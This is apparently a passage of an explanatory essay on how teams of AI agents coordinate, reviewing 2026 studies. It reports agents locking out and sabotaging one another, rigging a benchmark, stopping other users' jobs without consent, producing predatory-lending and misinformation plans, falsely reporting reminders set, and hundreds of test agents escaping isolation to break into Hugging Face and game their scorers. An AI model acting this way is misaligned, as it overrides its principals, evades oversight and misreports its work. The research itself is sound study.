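Only about a third of the failures in MAST arose between agents, so better conversation alone would not have prevented most of them. Cemri and colleagues improved one system, whose agents play the staff of a software company, by changing its workflow. One agent had been ending discussions without the chief executive's consent, and giving the chief executive the final say helped raise the success rate by 9.4%.

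In the MAST systems, a central program directed the agents, and they all shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares these systems with agents that keep private information and serve separate principals. In the second group, failing to ask for clarification does more damage, and some new failures appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. The developer's agents fall in between, since they have one principal but work on separate branches.

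### Promises that an agent cannot keep

A coding agent might tell its partner, "I'll let you know when the tests finish." If the agent runs only when somebody sends it a message, and nothing will start it again when the tests end, it cannot keep that promise, however sincerely it reasons. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for a promise to act later that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. They distinguish three kinds:

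- The agent has no tool for the action, as when it promises an email but cannot send one.
- The agent will not be running at the promised time.
- The promise depends on someone else, such as a colleague who "will call you back", and the agent has no way to pass on the request.

They also count two related failures, in which an agent reports that it has set a reminder when it has not, or promises a reminder but never uses the tool it has for setting one.

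Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests such as "remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Without tools or information about when they would run, four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, had a failure rate of 4.4%, which was lower mostly because it declined or asked a question instead of promising. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. Every model sometimes made a promise it could have kept but then didn't call the necessary tool.

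The researchers tried three remedies. Telling the open-weight models when they would run nearly halved their failures on requests they could not fulfil, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Adding an explicit rule to use the right tool or decline removed most failures, but the models then refused many requests they could have fulfilled. A separate program that checked each reply and had the model rewrite faulty ones removed even more failures, with fewer needless refusals.

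The promises Tang and colleagues tested were made to users, not teammates. But an agent with a duty to inform its partner makes the same kind of promise, and the partner can rely on that promise only if the agent is able to keep it. Under such a duty, B could take A's silence as a sign that A was still working. If A's software cannot send a message after its turn ends, however, B can infer nothing from the silence. The developer would have to give A a way to report, or tell B to check for itself.

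### Commitments that software can check

In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a program turns the agents' agreement into steps and checks those steps, so the agents do not rely on remembering what they agreed. Zhu and colleagues drew on joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM, and tested the system in the video game Minecraft.

In the main example, agent A has an order for a crafting table, but only agent B knows which of them is supposed to make it. If B is supposed to make it, A should hand over wooden planks. Otherwise, A should make the table and hand that over. Each agent has information the other needs, and an agent that guessed between two equally likely cases would be right at most half the time.

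A sends a proposal that lists its own steps and the steps it wants B to take. B's side can accept, reject or suggest an alternative, such as having A make the table. The program then checks that the two lists agree on what changes hands and that neither agent is waiting for something that depends on its own later work. If they pass, the program records two obligations:

- A owes B the delivery of the planks.
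- B owes A the finished table, once B has received the planks.

The program checks B's inventory to confirm the delivery, so A cannot meet its obligation just by saying it has delivered. B has no obligation until the program confirms the delivery. Under a joint intention, by contrast, both agents would be committed from the start to making the table, and B would have some reason to help if A could not find any wood.

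Zhu and colleagues also distinguish keeping a commitment from completing the task. Both agents may do everything they agreed to and still fail because they chose the wrong agent to make the table. A program that checks only whether agents keep their commitments would miss this failure.

The measured gains are mostly in speed. With small 0.8-billion-parameter models trained for the purpose, GenCoord's compact proposals led to the same task success as ordinary sentences, but cut the typical time to reach a commitment by 68% and the volume of messages by 93%. A wordier structured format with the same content was almost as slow as sentences, so most of the time saved came from writing less. With a larger DeepSeek model, agents completed nearly all the tasks using either compact proposals or ordinary sentences, but the sentences required 2.8 times as much generated text. Letting the agents commit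 to several steps at once, instead of deciding each one separately, raised success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 91.3% to 98.1%.

The method suits Minecraft because the designers can list every skill in advance and a program can check results, such as the number of planks collected. For the search feature, the developer could make A responsible for a function that passes an agreed test, and B responsible for the page once the test passes. The test would catch A's function returning a list when B expected a dictionary, but only if it checked for that.

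### Building something large together

Agents have less need for a shared plan when their results don't have to fit together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, a task where an agent that overlooked a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work. Running Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while separate agents that each searched an assigned area found 21 with about a quarter as much generated text. Roughly half of the group's finds lay outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text. The group built its own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and each method found flaws the other missed, with only 12 found by both.

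A game is different, because its parts have to run together. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a repository. When an agent finished a piece of work, it opened a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its code into the main version. Anthropic tracked the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents:

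| Models | Pull requests merged | Sharing of files |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6** | Few | Agents worked on the same files, and their changes often conflicted |
| **Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview** | Most | Agents kept almost entirely to their own files |
| **Sonnet 5** | Most | Agents contributed to one another's files |

The two earliest models did worse as the groups grew. With 80 agents, one opened 876 pull requests and the other 980, but they completed only a small share and abandoned many that conflicted. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the agents avoided conflicts by staying out of one another's files. A best-responding agent might do the same if it expected any change it made to its teammates' files to conflict with their work. Dividing the files can also be a good shared plan, but the agents still have to make the separate parts fit together.

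Telling the agents how to organise themselves made little difference. Some groups had assigned roles, such as programming, art or testing, and in others one agent acted as chief executive and gave out the work. All the games were bad. They ran at speeds that did not suit people, and their screens were hard to understand. Sonnet 5's agents could work on the same files without blocking one another, which is an advance, but they did not produce a better game.

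Simple games may help a principal predict which models will work well in a team. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models. In one of their games, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each receives

2 × (the lowest effort anyone chose) − (the player's own effort).

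If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10. A player that expects someone to choose 3 does best by also choosing 3, since choosing 10 would lose 4 points. High effort is the best plan for the group, but it is a best response only for a player that expects all nine others to choose high effort too. Models that chose higher efforts also wrote more accurate scientific reports when copies of them worked as a team, even after Kumar and colleagues controlled for differences in general ability. This correlation does not show that cooperative habits caused the better reports, but the games needed far less computation than a full trial of the team.

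### Using the work of an unknown partner

Agents can complete a task together without knowing that they have partners. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic problems and a shared place to store values. The instructions described the store as a way to avoid repeating work and did not mention other agents.

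Two of the agents each had half of a problem. One had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and the other the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. They could succeed only if each saved its result in the store and then found the other's there.

With GPT-6 Astra, both agents gave the right answer in 48 of 50 runs, and in 50 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from the same instructions. With Claude Sonnet 5, both agents were never right in the first version and were right only once in the second. Sonnet 5 did worse mostly because its agents rarely saved their half, which left their partners nothing to find. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, Sonnet 5 succeeded in 48 of 50 runs.

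Every agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, so the agents had to look again after values were saved. The instructions ended by telling them to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without those words, GPT-6 Astra's success fell from 49 of 50 runs to 1, and in the second researcher's version from 47 to 0. The agents also saved their halves less often. The exact wording mattered too, as the model succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs when the second researcher wrote new instructions with a similar reminder.

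Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared environment *stigmergy*, and first described it in termites building nests. A developer could give her agents a shared store and a one-sentence instruction to check it again, and they might exchange results without messaging each other.

But these agents did not have a joint intention. They had no reason to believe that they had a partner, so they could not hold mutual beliefs with one or owe it anything. Abrahamsson and colleagues also ran the experiment with exactly the same instructions but a separate store for each agent. GPT-6 Astra's agents still saved their halves in every run, but they never succeeded. The agents could not tell the two conditions apart at the outset, so they started with the same intentions in both, and only the hidden connection between their stores explains the difference in success.

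One agent saved its answer, 52, in the store under the name "eighth_term", and an agent with a similar problem replaced it with 77. When the first agent looked again, it wrote in its notes that the cached value was incorrect and submitted 52. It had mistaken a teammate's correct answer for an error in its own records. If it had known about the teammate, it could have saved its answer under a different name and left the teammate's alone.

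## Conflicting instructions, scarce resources and unreliable teammates

The agent that replaced a teammate's saved answer did so by accident, because it did not know it had a teammate. Agents with contradictory instructions have a reason to undo one another's work on purpose. Contradictory instructions are one kind of *pressure*, meaning any condition that makes it difficult, risky or unclear for an agent to do its part. Other kinds include scarce resources, faulty teammates and deadlines. Best-response reasoning and joint intention can call for different reactions to these pressures.

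### Three orders for one program

Suppose the developer asks A to rewrite the shop's site in one programming language, then forgets and asks B to rewrite it in another. A's best response depends on what it counts as its payoff. If A counts only carrying out its own instruction, B is an opponent, and A gains by restoring its version whenever B replaces it. A gains even more by locking B out of the site.

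If A's payoff is the site's value to the developer, A has to consider that she may now prefer B's language. Suppose the site is worth 10 to her in the language she prefers and 4 in the other, and A thinks she is equally likely to prefer either one. Winning the contest is then worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 on average, minus any damage the contest does. Asking her secures the site worth 10 but interrupts her, so A should ask as long as the interruption reduces that value by less than 3.

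Partners with a joint intention would also speak up, because they have a duty to inform each other. But agents that have never heard of each other have no duties to each other, so the theory gives them no guidance until they meet and agree on something.

Anthropic created a conflict of this kind with three copies of a model, each on its own virtual machine. It told each copy to migrate the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, from Python to a different language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic carried out 120 four-hour runs per model.

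With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. They shut down one another's programs, cut off one another's access to the server, and disguised their own programs so the others would not remove them. A best-responding agent that cared only about its own instruction might have done the same. But the agents were wrong about their rivals, who were following orders just as they were.

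Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In a truce, all three agents agreed on a resolution. In a settlement by force, one agent locked out the others, and in a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. The remaining runs never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

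The stronger models were less peaceful than their truces suggest. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and in some runs the agents then undid the lockout and agreed on a truce. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities, and that a more skilled agent can use force sooner. A truce after a lockout is better for the principal than a lasting lockout, but the agents may already have destroyed useful work.

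In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. An agent with the developer's payoff would have done roughly the same at the start. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up their own instructions. Agents can keep to a shared plan that their principal never wanted, and in these runs nobody who had given the agents instructions had approved their agreement.

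The experiment does not establish that the agents knew they had a common principal, because Anthropic does not report telling them whether their orders came from the same person. They could see that they were all working on one backend, which suggests a single owner, and one Mythos Preview agent worried that locking the others out might harm real colleagues. If each agent thought it was defending its own user's project against outsiders, the agents used excessive force on behalf of what they took to be separate principals. If they knew they had the same principal, they failed to see that she could not want all three migrations. Repeating the experiment with the principal named in all three instructions could help distinguish between these explanations.

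### Competing for a limited supply

When many agents need the same scarce resource, each can gain by taking more of it even though the group loses. Agents flooded Anthropic's job queue with requests, and in one run only about one in 20,000 was accepted. If such agents serve one principal, the extra requests only change which job runs first, and they use up capacity. Agents with a shared plan could agree on an order and send one request per job.

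Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can settle on such rules. It says the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and motivations and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether communication is enough when agents share a resource on behalf of different people. They compared a *coordinator*, one agent that served everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent. Only some teams could exchange messages. The tests covered 77 scenarios in four environments and up to five models, and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

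In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that models process, but their overnight jobs need 288 million. Nadia needs her results for a launch review on Monday, while Rosa says hers can wait until Friday. An agent that best-responds for its own user has a reason to keep that user's jobs running until the budget is gone. Agents with a joint intention to use the night well would compare their users' needs, and Rosa's agent would withdraw her jobs.

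Many of the agents took no action at all. Among Sonnet 5's agents, the share that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Jobs started automatically, so a team that cut none of them spent its budget on work that never finished. With messages, Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible value and its coordinator 64%, while Sonnet 5's teams achieved 12% and its coordinator 32%. Without messages, Opus 5's teams achieved 7% and Sonnet 5's teams 2%.

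GPT and Qwen agents often intervened by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. They did this about four to seven times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Stopping the less important jobs might have been good management if all the jobs had belonged to one principal, but they belonged to four separate users, so the agents were overriding people they did not represent.

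Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four environments. The table gives Opus 5's results for teams that could exchange messages:

| Shared resource | Team | Coordinator | Remedy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 30% | 64% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator |
| **Time to merge code before a release** | 81% | 92% | A team lead, an order of priority known to everyone, and an early decision to drop the last item. The team reached 97% |
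| **Clinic calendar** | 70.5% | 84.3% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day, before the call ended, and to act on information from any caller. The team reached 95.3% |
| **Group order or booking** | About half the coordinator's rate | | A block on checking out before reading all messages. On a second try, 73.1% of failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% without the block |

The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan. The clinic was fully booked, so an agent could fit in an urgent patient only by moving someone else's routine appointment. A run succeeded only if the urgent patient got a timely booking and the patient who was moved got a new appointment. In the last environment, a run succeeded if the final order or booking respected one user's particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

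These remedies do not work equally well in every environment. A lead helped when nobody was taking charge of the budget, but letting only a lead check out the group order rescued 47.4% of the failed runs, hardly more than running them again. The lead's advantage over the coordinator may also be due to their different instructions. Paliskara and colleagues told every lead to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but they told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

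The experiments do not isolate the effect of having a common principal, because the coordinator also has more information than each agent in a team. The coordinator serves everyone and has all the requests in one context, while each agent in a team serves one person and starts with only that person's request. Isolating the effect would require comparing teams whose agents all serve the same person with teams whose agents serve different people.

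The code-merging remedy comes closest to this. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the release manager's order of priority, so they had a common ranking as well as their own users' requests. Opus 5's agents then did about as well without a lead as with one. Sonnet 5's agents did too, once they were also told to drop the last item. This suggests that much of the loss came from the lack of a common ranking, though the researchers tried the remedy with a lead in only three scenarios, with five runs each.

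### A teammate that cannot be relied on

An agent using best responses can treat a faulty teammate like a faulty machine, lowering its estimate of how often the teammate does its part and taking over the work if that would benefit the team more. An agent with a joint intention has a harder decision, because it may not quit on suspicion alone, and the teammate can do a lot of damage before the agent is sure.

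In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) tested teams that sometimes included an unreliable agent. Four agents running GPT-5.4 mini had 180 seconds to serve as many soups as possible in a simulated kitchen. Each had a job, and they could chat while they worked. In some runs, hidden instructions made Player 2 misbehave about 30% of the time but stay cooperative in conversation. As the *Reneger*, it promised one task and did another; as the *Misallocator*, it took over its teammates' tasks; and as the *Disruptor*, it put ingredients where the others had to go out of their way to fetch them.

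Heo and colleagues ran each of these teams, and one without a faulty cook, in three kitchens. They also used two sets of instructions, a weaker one that asked agents to point out bottlenecks and a stronger one that told them to name whoever was causing the trouble. With 30 runs of each combination, that made 720 runs. The results with the weaker instructions were:

| Faulty cook | First sign of awareness, out of 250 actions | Player 2 named | Player 2 named and problem described in one message | Soups served |
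|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | | | | 7.4 |
| **Reneger** | 47 | 90% | 61% | 6.0 |
| **Misallocator** | 42 | 88% | 54% | 6.3 |
| **Disruptor** | 77 | 97% | 31% | 4.7 |

The high naming rates overstate how well the teams understood what was wrong. A request to Player 2 to bring the tomatoes counted as naming the culprit, but a cook might say the same to a slow partner. With the Disruptor, agents typically repeated such requests and said nothing about the state of the kitchen. They could see that an ingredient was missing, but not that Player 2 had put it in an awkward place several steps earlier.

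A calculation with the rates that Heo and colleagues measured shows why the Reneger should be easy to spot. Player 2 acted against its own words on 29.4% of the relevant occasions as a Reneger, and on 1.8% when nothing was wrong. Suppose a teammate starts with a 10% suspicion. If the first promise it checks turns out to be broken, Bayes' rule raises the suspicion to

(0.1 × 0.294) / (0.1 × 0.294 + 0.9 × 0.018), or about 64%.

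A second broken promise raises it to 97%. The Disruptor's misplaced ingredients are nearly as strong evidence (29.6% against 2.1%), but a teammate must compare the distances to several tables to recognise them as misplaced.

Player 2 followed hidden instructions that the chat could not change, so the others could recover only by reorganising their own work. In 48.3% of the corrective messages about the Reneger, the speaker acted as a best-responding agent would, taking over a task instead of telling Player 2 what to do. Teams clearly recovered after noticing the Reneger but hardly at all after noticing the Disruptor. Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery requires a single message that both names the culprit and describes the problem. They may be right, but the comparison cannot show that better messages would have helped, because the Disruptor's damage was also the hardest to trace and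 repair.

Telling agents to be more suspicious helped teams with a faulty cook but hurt teams without one. Under the stronger instructions, teams with a Disruptor served 4.8 soups instead of 2.7, and teams with a Misallocator served 6.5 instead of 5.0. But teams with no faulty cook fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0, because their members mistook ordinary delays for somebody's failure, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

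By these figures, the stronger instructions gain 2.1 soups if there is a Disruptor and lose 3.0 if every cook is sound. A principal who thought those were the only two possibilities should use the stronger instructions only if the chance of a Disruptor were above 3.0/(3.0 + 2.1), or about 59%. The threshold may be even higher, because Heo and colleagues elsewhere give an average of 4.7 soups for Disruptor teams under the weaker instructions, which would leave almost no gain. They also report two different averages for sound teams, 7.4 and 8.0, but the loss in those teams is large with either one.

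Tests with Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model gave the same ordering, with the Disruptor the slowest to detect and the most damaging. In a smaller test that moved the fault to another cook, teams took much longer (about 120 to 140 actions) to notice a Disruptor at the end of the line, and they tended to blame the cooks who supplied it.

Anthropic studied a faulty source of information instead of a faulty worker. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four simple scripted scouts. One scout lied about relevant facts at a fixed rate. The agent was not told that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could identify the liar from contradictions. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

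This tests whether an agent can form an accurate belief about its teammates, which best-response reasoning requires and joint intention largely assumes. It does not test what several agents would do after one of them had identified the liar. An agent that learns to distrust the teammate who disagrees with the rest may also do worse when that teammate is right, as in the hidden-profile tasks, where one member holds a fact that should change the group's mind. Anthropic points out that making agents generally more or less trusting would solve one of these problems and worsen the other. An agent needs to consider who is speaking and whether anyone else can confirm what they say.

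### Working against the clock

A deadline changes the best response even when the teammate behaves as before. Suppose A has an offer worth 8 and hopes for one worth 9, and a failure to agree is worth nothing. Holding out is the better choice only if A's chance of getting the better offer in time is above 8/9, or about 89%. Holding out may be reasonable with five minutes left but not with 20 seconds. A time limit in a shared plan, like the Friday cut-off for the search feature, also helps only if the partners can tell the time.

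Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, found that language models did not keep track of time well. They had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Agents running the chat version of GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the time remaining.

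The agents could have estimated the time themselves, because both knew that the simulation timed each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. At that rate, an average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds, and 600 words used up a 240-second limit. When Sehgal and colleagues set a limit of five to nine messages instead, at least 98% of the pairs reached a deal.

Pairs reached even more deals when every message carried a note that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency than when they saw the exact number of seconds left. The agents therefore needed to adjust how readily they accepted an offer, as well as know how much time was left. But the note appeared from the beginning, so it may have made them less demanding throughout.

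These results come from bargaining between agents with private payoffs and partly conflicting interests. Two agents with a common payoff would have no reason to hold out for a larger share. They could still miss a deadline by discussing the plan for too long, but the size of the effect may be quite different. The effect also varied widely between the models, all of which date from 2025. GPT-4.1's deal rate rose from 44.7% to 72.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either version. Only five of the ten comparisons were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

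### Missing information or faulty reasoning

When a team fails under pressure, giving its members the information they lacked can help locate the cause. If they then succeed, the missing information was probably the cause. If they fail in the same way, the cause must be how they use the information or what they are trying to achieve.

Group orders in *Worse Together* failed partly because the agent placing the order often had not yet received the special request. In 94% to 99% of the runs in which a team placed its order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it. But the request was in that agent's context when it did so in only 47% to 67% of runs, because agents could check out before they had received all their messages. Agents respected the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in their context, compared with 19% to 36% when it was not. Even agents that had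 the request therefore failed to respect it about a third of the time or more.

In the clinic scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues varied whether each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call or over two to five calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's coordinator beat its team by 36 percentage points when the facts were spread over several calls, but the difference was only 4 points when they came in one call. For Opus 5, the difference was 14 points with several calls and 12 with one.

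In 57% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's agents missed, the agent dealing with the patient had every urgent fact by its last action. The agents commonly booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment, and new instructions about what to prioritize removed most of these failures. In these cases, the agents needed a clearer account of what the clinic wanted, not more medical facts or better predictions of their teammates.

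In the migration experiment, every model started out equally uninformed about the other agents. That may explain why they all began by fighting, but not why Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and Sonnet 4.6 usually did not. Best-response reasoning and joint intention both require an agent to consider what the others are trying to do, and Anthropic suspects that the weaker models failed to do this.

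*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives the clearest case of faulty reasoning. Nine agents each had one job to finish and one round left. Without seeing the others' choices, each agent could send its job to a large server that could take six jobs or a small one that could take two. A status report still listed the large server as down, but a newer record showed that it had just completed a job.

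The best possible total was eight jobs. With four of the five models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly every agent chose the large server, and the groups completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured the small server, and their groups completed 4.9.

Sending every job to the large server is not an equilibrium, because if the other eight agents choose it, the ninth has a 6/9 chance of finishing its job there but is certain to finish on the small server. An agent concerned with just its own job should choose the large server only if it thinks each of the others is less than about 81% likely to choose it. Indistinguishable copies trying to maximize the total number of jobs completed would each choose it about 74% of the time, completing 7.4 jobs on average. The agents' choices fit neither the self-interested pattern nor the one that maximizes the total.

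The agents did not know how many of them remained. When Ezaki and colleagues gave two of the models this number, Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose the large server every time, and GPT-6 Luna chose it no less often on average. Knowing the number did not lead the agents to work out what the others would do.

Giving agents an unexplained random number helped some models more. Groups running GPT-6.1 Sol completed 7.25 jobs when each agent had a different number, compared with 5.12 when all nine had the same one. For Gemini the figures were 7.25 and 5.50. The different numbers contained no facts about the servers, but they gave the agents a basis for choosing differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored its number until the instructions included a rule for using it. When the rule sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the small server and the rest to the large one, Haiku and Sol both completed 7.46 jobs.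 Someone in charge of all nine agents could number them from 1 to 9 and send the first two to the small server, and the group would then complete all eight jobs.

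## When the group's plan is not what the principal wants

Nine agents that complete all eight jobs have served their principal only if she wanted those jobs done. If she did not, good coordination makes things worse, because the agents carry out the wrong plan more thoroughly.

Suppose the developer tells her two agents to make as many automated tests pass as they can. She wrote the tests with made-up customers who all have different names, but many customers in her real shop share a name, so a dictionary keyed by name would lose records.

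| What the agents use | Tests passed | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Two dictionaries** | 10 | −5 |
| **Two lists** | 1 | 1 |
| **One of each** | 0 | 0 |

The number of tests passed is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what she wants. The game is the usual Hi-Lo game when scored by the proxy. Agents that reason as a team choose dictionaries and leave her 5 worse off, and best-responding agents do the same unless each expects the other to use lists. She would be better off with two agents that exchanged lists out of habit, or even with two that failed to match. In delegation-game terms, the agents are aligned with each other but not with their principal.

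Neither joint intention nor best-response reasoning includes a check that the payoff matches the principal's aim. A joint intention offers some protection because partners must tell each other if their reason for the task no longer holds, but one of them has to notice first. If A has seen only the customer records and B has read only the tests, neither may know enough to see the problem.

### Dividing the work and losing the constraint

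*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same model behaves alone and in a team. The study came from Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. Its "AI organisations" are teams whose agents have different roles, exchange messages and share a goal.

The study used twelve simulated tasks. In ten, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client that wanted something like higher profits or lower costs. Each of these drew on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. False news stories tended to attract more views, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so the business goal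 conflicted with the ethical one.

A language model scored the proposals for business value and for how well they followed the principles Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. To score the software, Shen and colleagues ran it and measured views, costs, false stories and missed sepsis cases. On average, teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics.

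Infobae describes a case in which a bank wanted to raise its margins with new loans. The single agent recognised that targeting the most profitable customers would be predatory lending, so it refused and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team planned a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

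Single agents also refused more of the requests, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the difference between single agents' and teams' ethics scores fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams' proposals lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

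The transcripts suggest how the teams lost sight of the ethical constraint. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did not. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them. The objectors had warned their colleagues, as a joint intention requires, but the warnings could not produce mutual belief when colleagues ignored them.

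Reviewers did not reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had developed a more balanced method but approved the proposal without comment. Adding reviews did not close the gap between teams and single agents.

With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two of the three settings:

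| Setting | Team's ethics score minus single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same difference, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| **News recommender** | −0.14 | −0.14 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Two GPT models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, and GPT-5 mini struggled to work in a team at all.

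These scores measure how well the agents followed their maker's principles, which may differ from what the client wanted. The clients asked for profit, and the teams offered more of it. The loan scenario is based on Countrywide Financial, which paid a settlement of more than $300 million over a similar plan. A bank would presumably not want such a plan, but the simulation had no real client who could confirm this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that studies of this kind do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The results do show that a model's good behaviour when working alone is weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave.

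### Joining because others have joined

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines how the agents cooperated. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the scoring worked.

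The agents divided the work and set rules for when one could veto or delay another's action. When one agent's stolen access stopped working, it told the others, as a partner with a duty to inform them would.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| **To learn about the scorer or gain access to it** | 97 |
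| **To find solutions or records of other attempts** | 89 |
| **Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour** | 25 |
| **To help peers or the group, or to return help** | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail. If it is accurate, it suggests that best-response reasoning could explain much of the cooperation. Each agent was trying to get a passing score, and a large group was more likely than a lone agent to find something useful.

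But some agents sacrificed their own chances to help the group by running tests that could end their work early. One had promised to run such a test, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result would help hundreds. The first agent was reluctant, but reasoned that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and appears to have run the test. Joint intentions are supposed to survive a member's passing doubts, and in this case that persistence kept a harmful plan going.

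The agents also treated one another's participation as a reason to take part. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but noted that the task was impossible and "peers doing it", and decided to continue. Other agents' behaviour can be evidence that something is allowed. If an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that an action is permitted, and each peer is twice as likely to take the action if it is permitted than if it isn't, seeing five peers independently take it should raise the estimate to 78%. If four of them followed the first, the estimate should rise only to 18%. The agents in the Hugging Face case could not rely even on this argument, because they often stated that what they were doing was not intended.

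Ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and none that tried to alert a human. Some took their concerns to the group's message board, treating it as the authority. The group sometimes restrained its members. When one agent asked for consent to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied. Agents also began to sign messages so that others could check who had sent them. But *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out that an agent can verify every partner and every fact and still knowingly act without permission.

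A single incident can show that supposedly isolated agents can organise themselves against their instructions, but not how often they would. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to recruit. He also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrating agent made them more inclined to defer to others. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. A fair test of the group's influence would compare these agents with similar agents that had the same impossible tasks but could not communicate.

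### Who may release a promise

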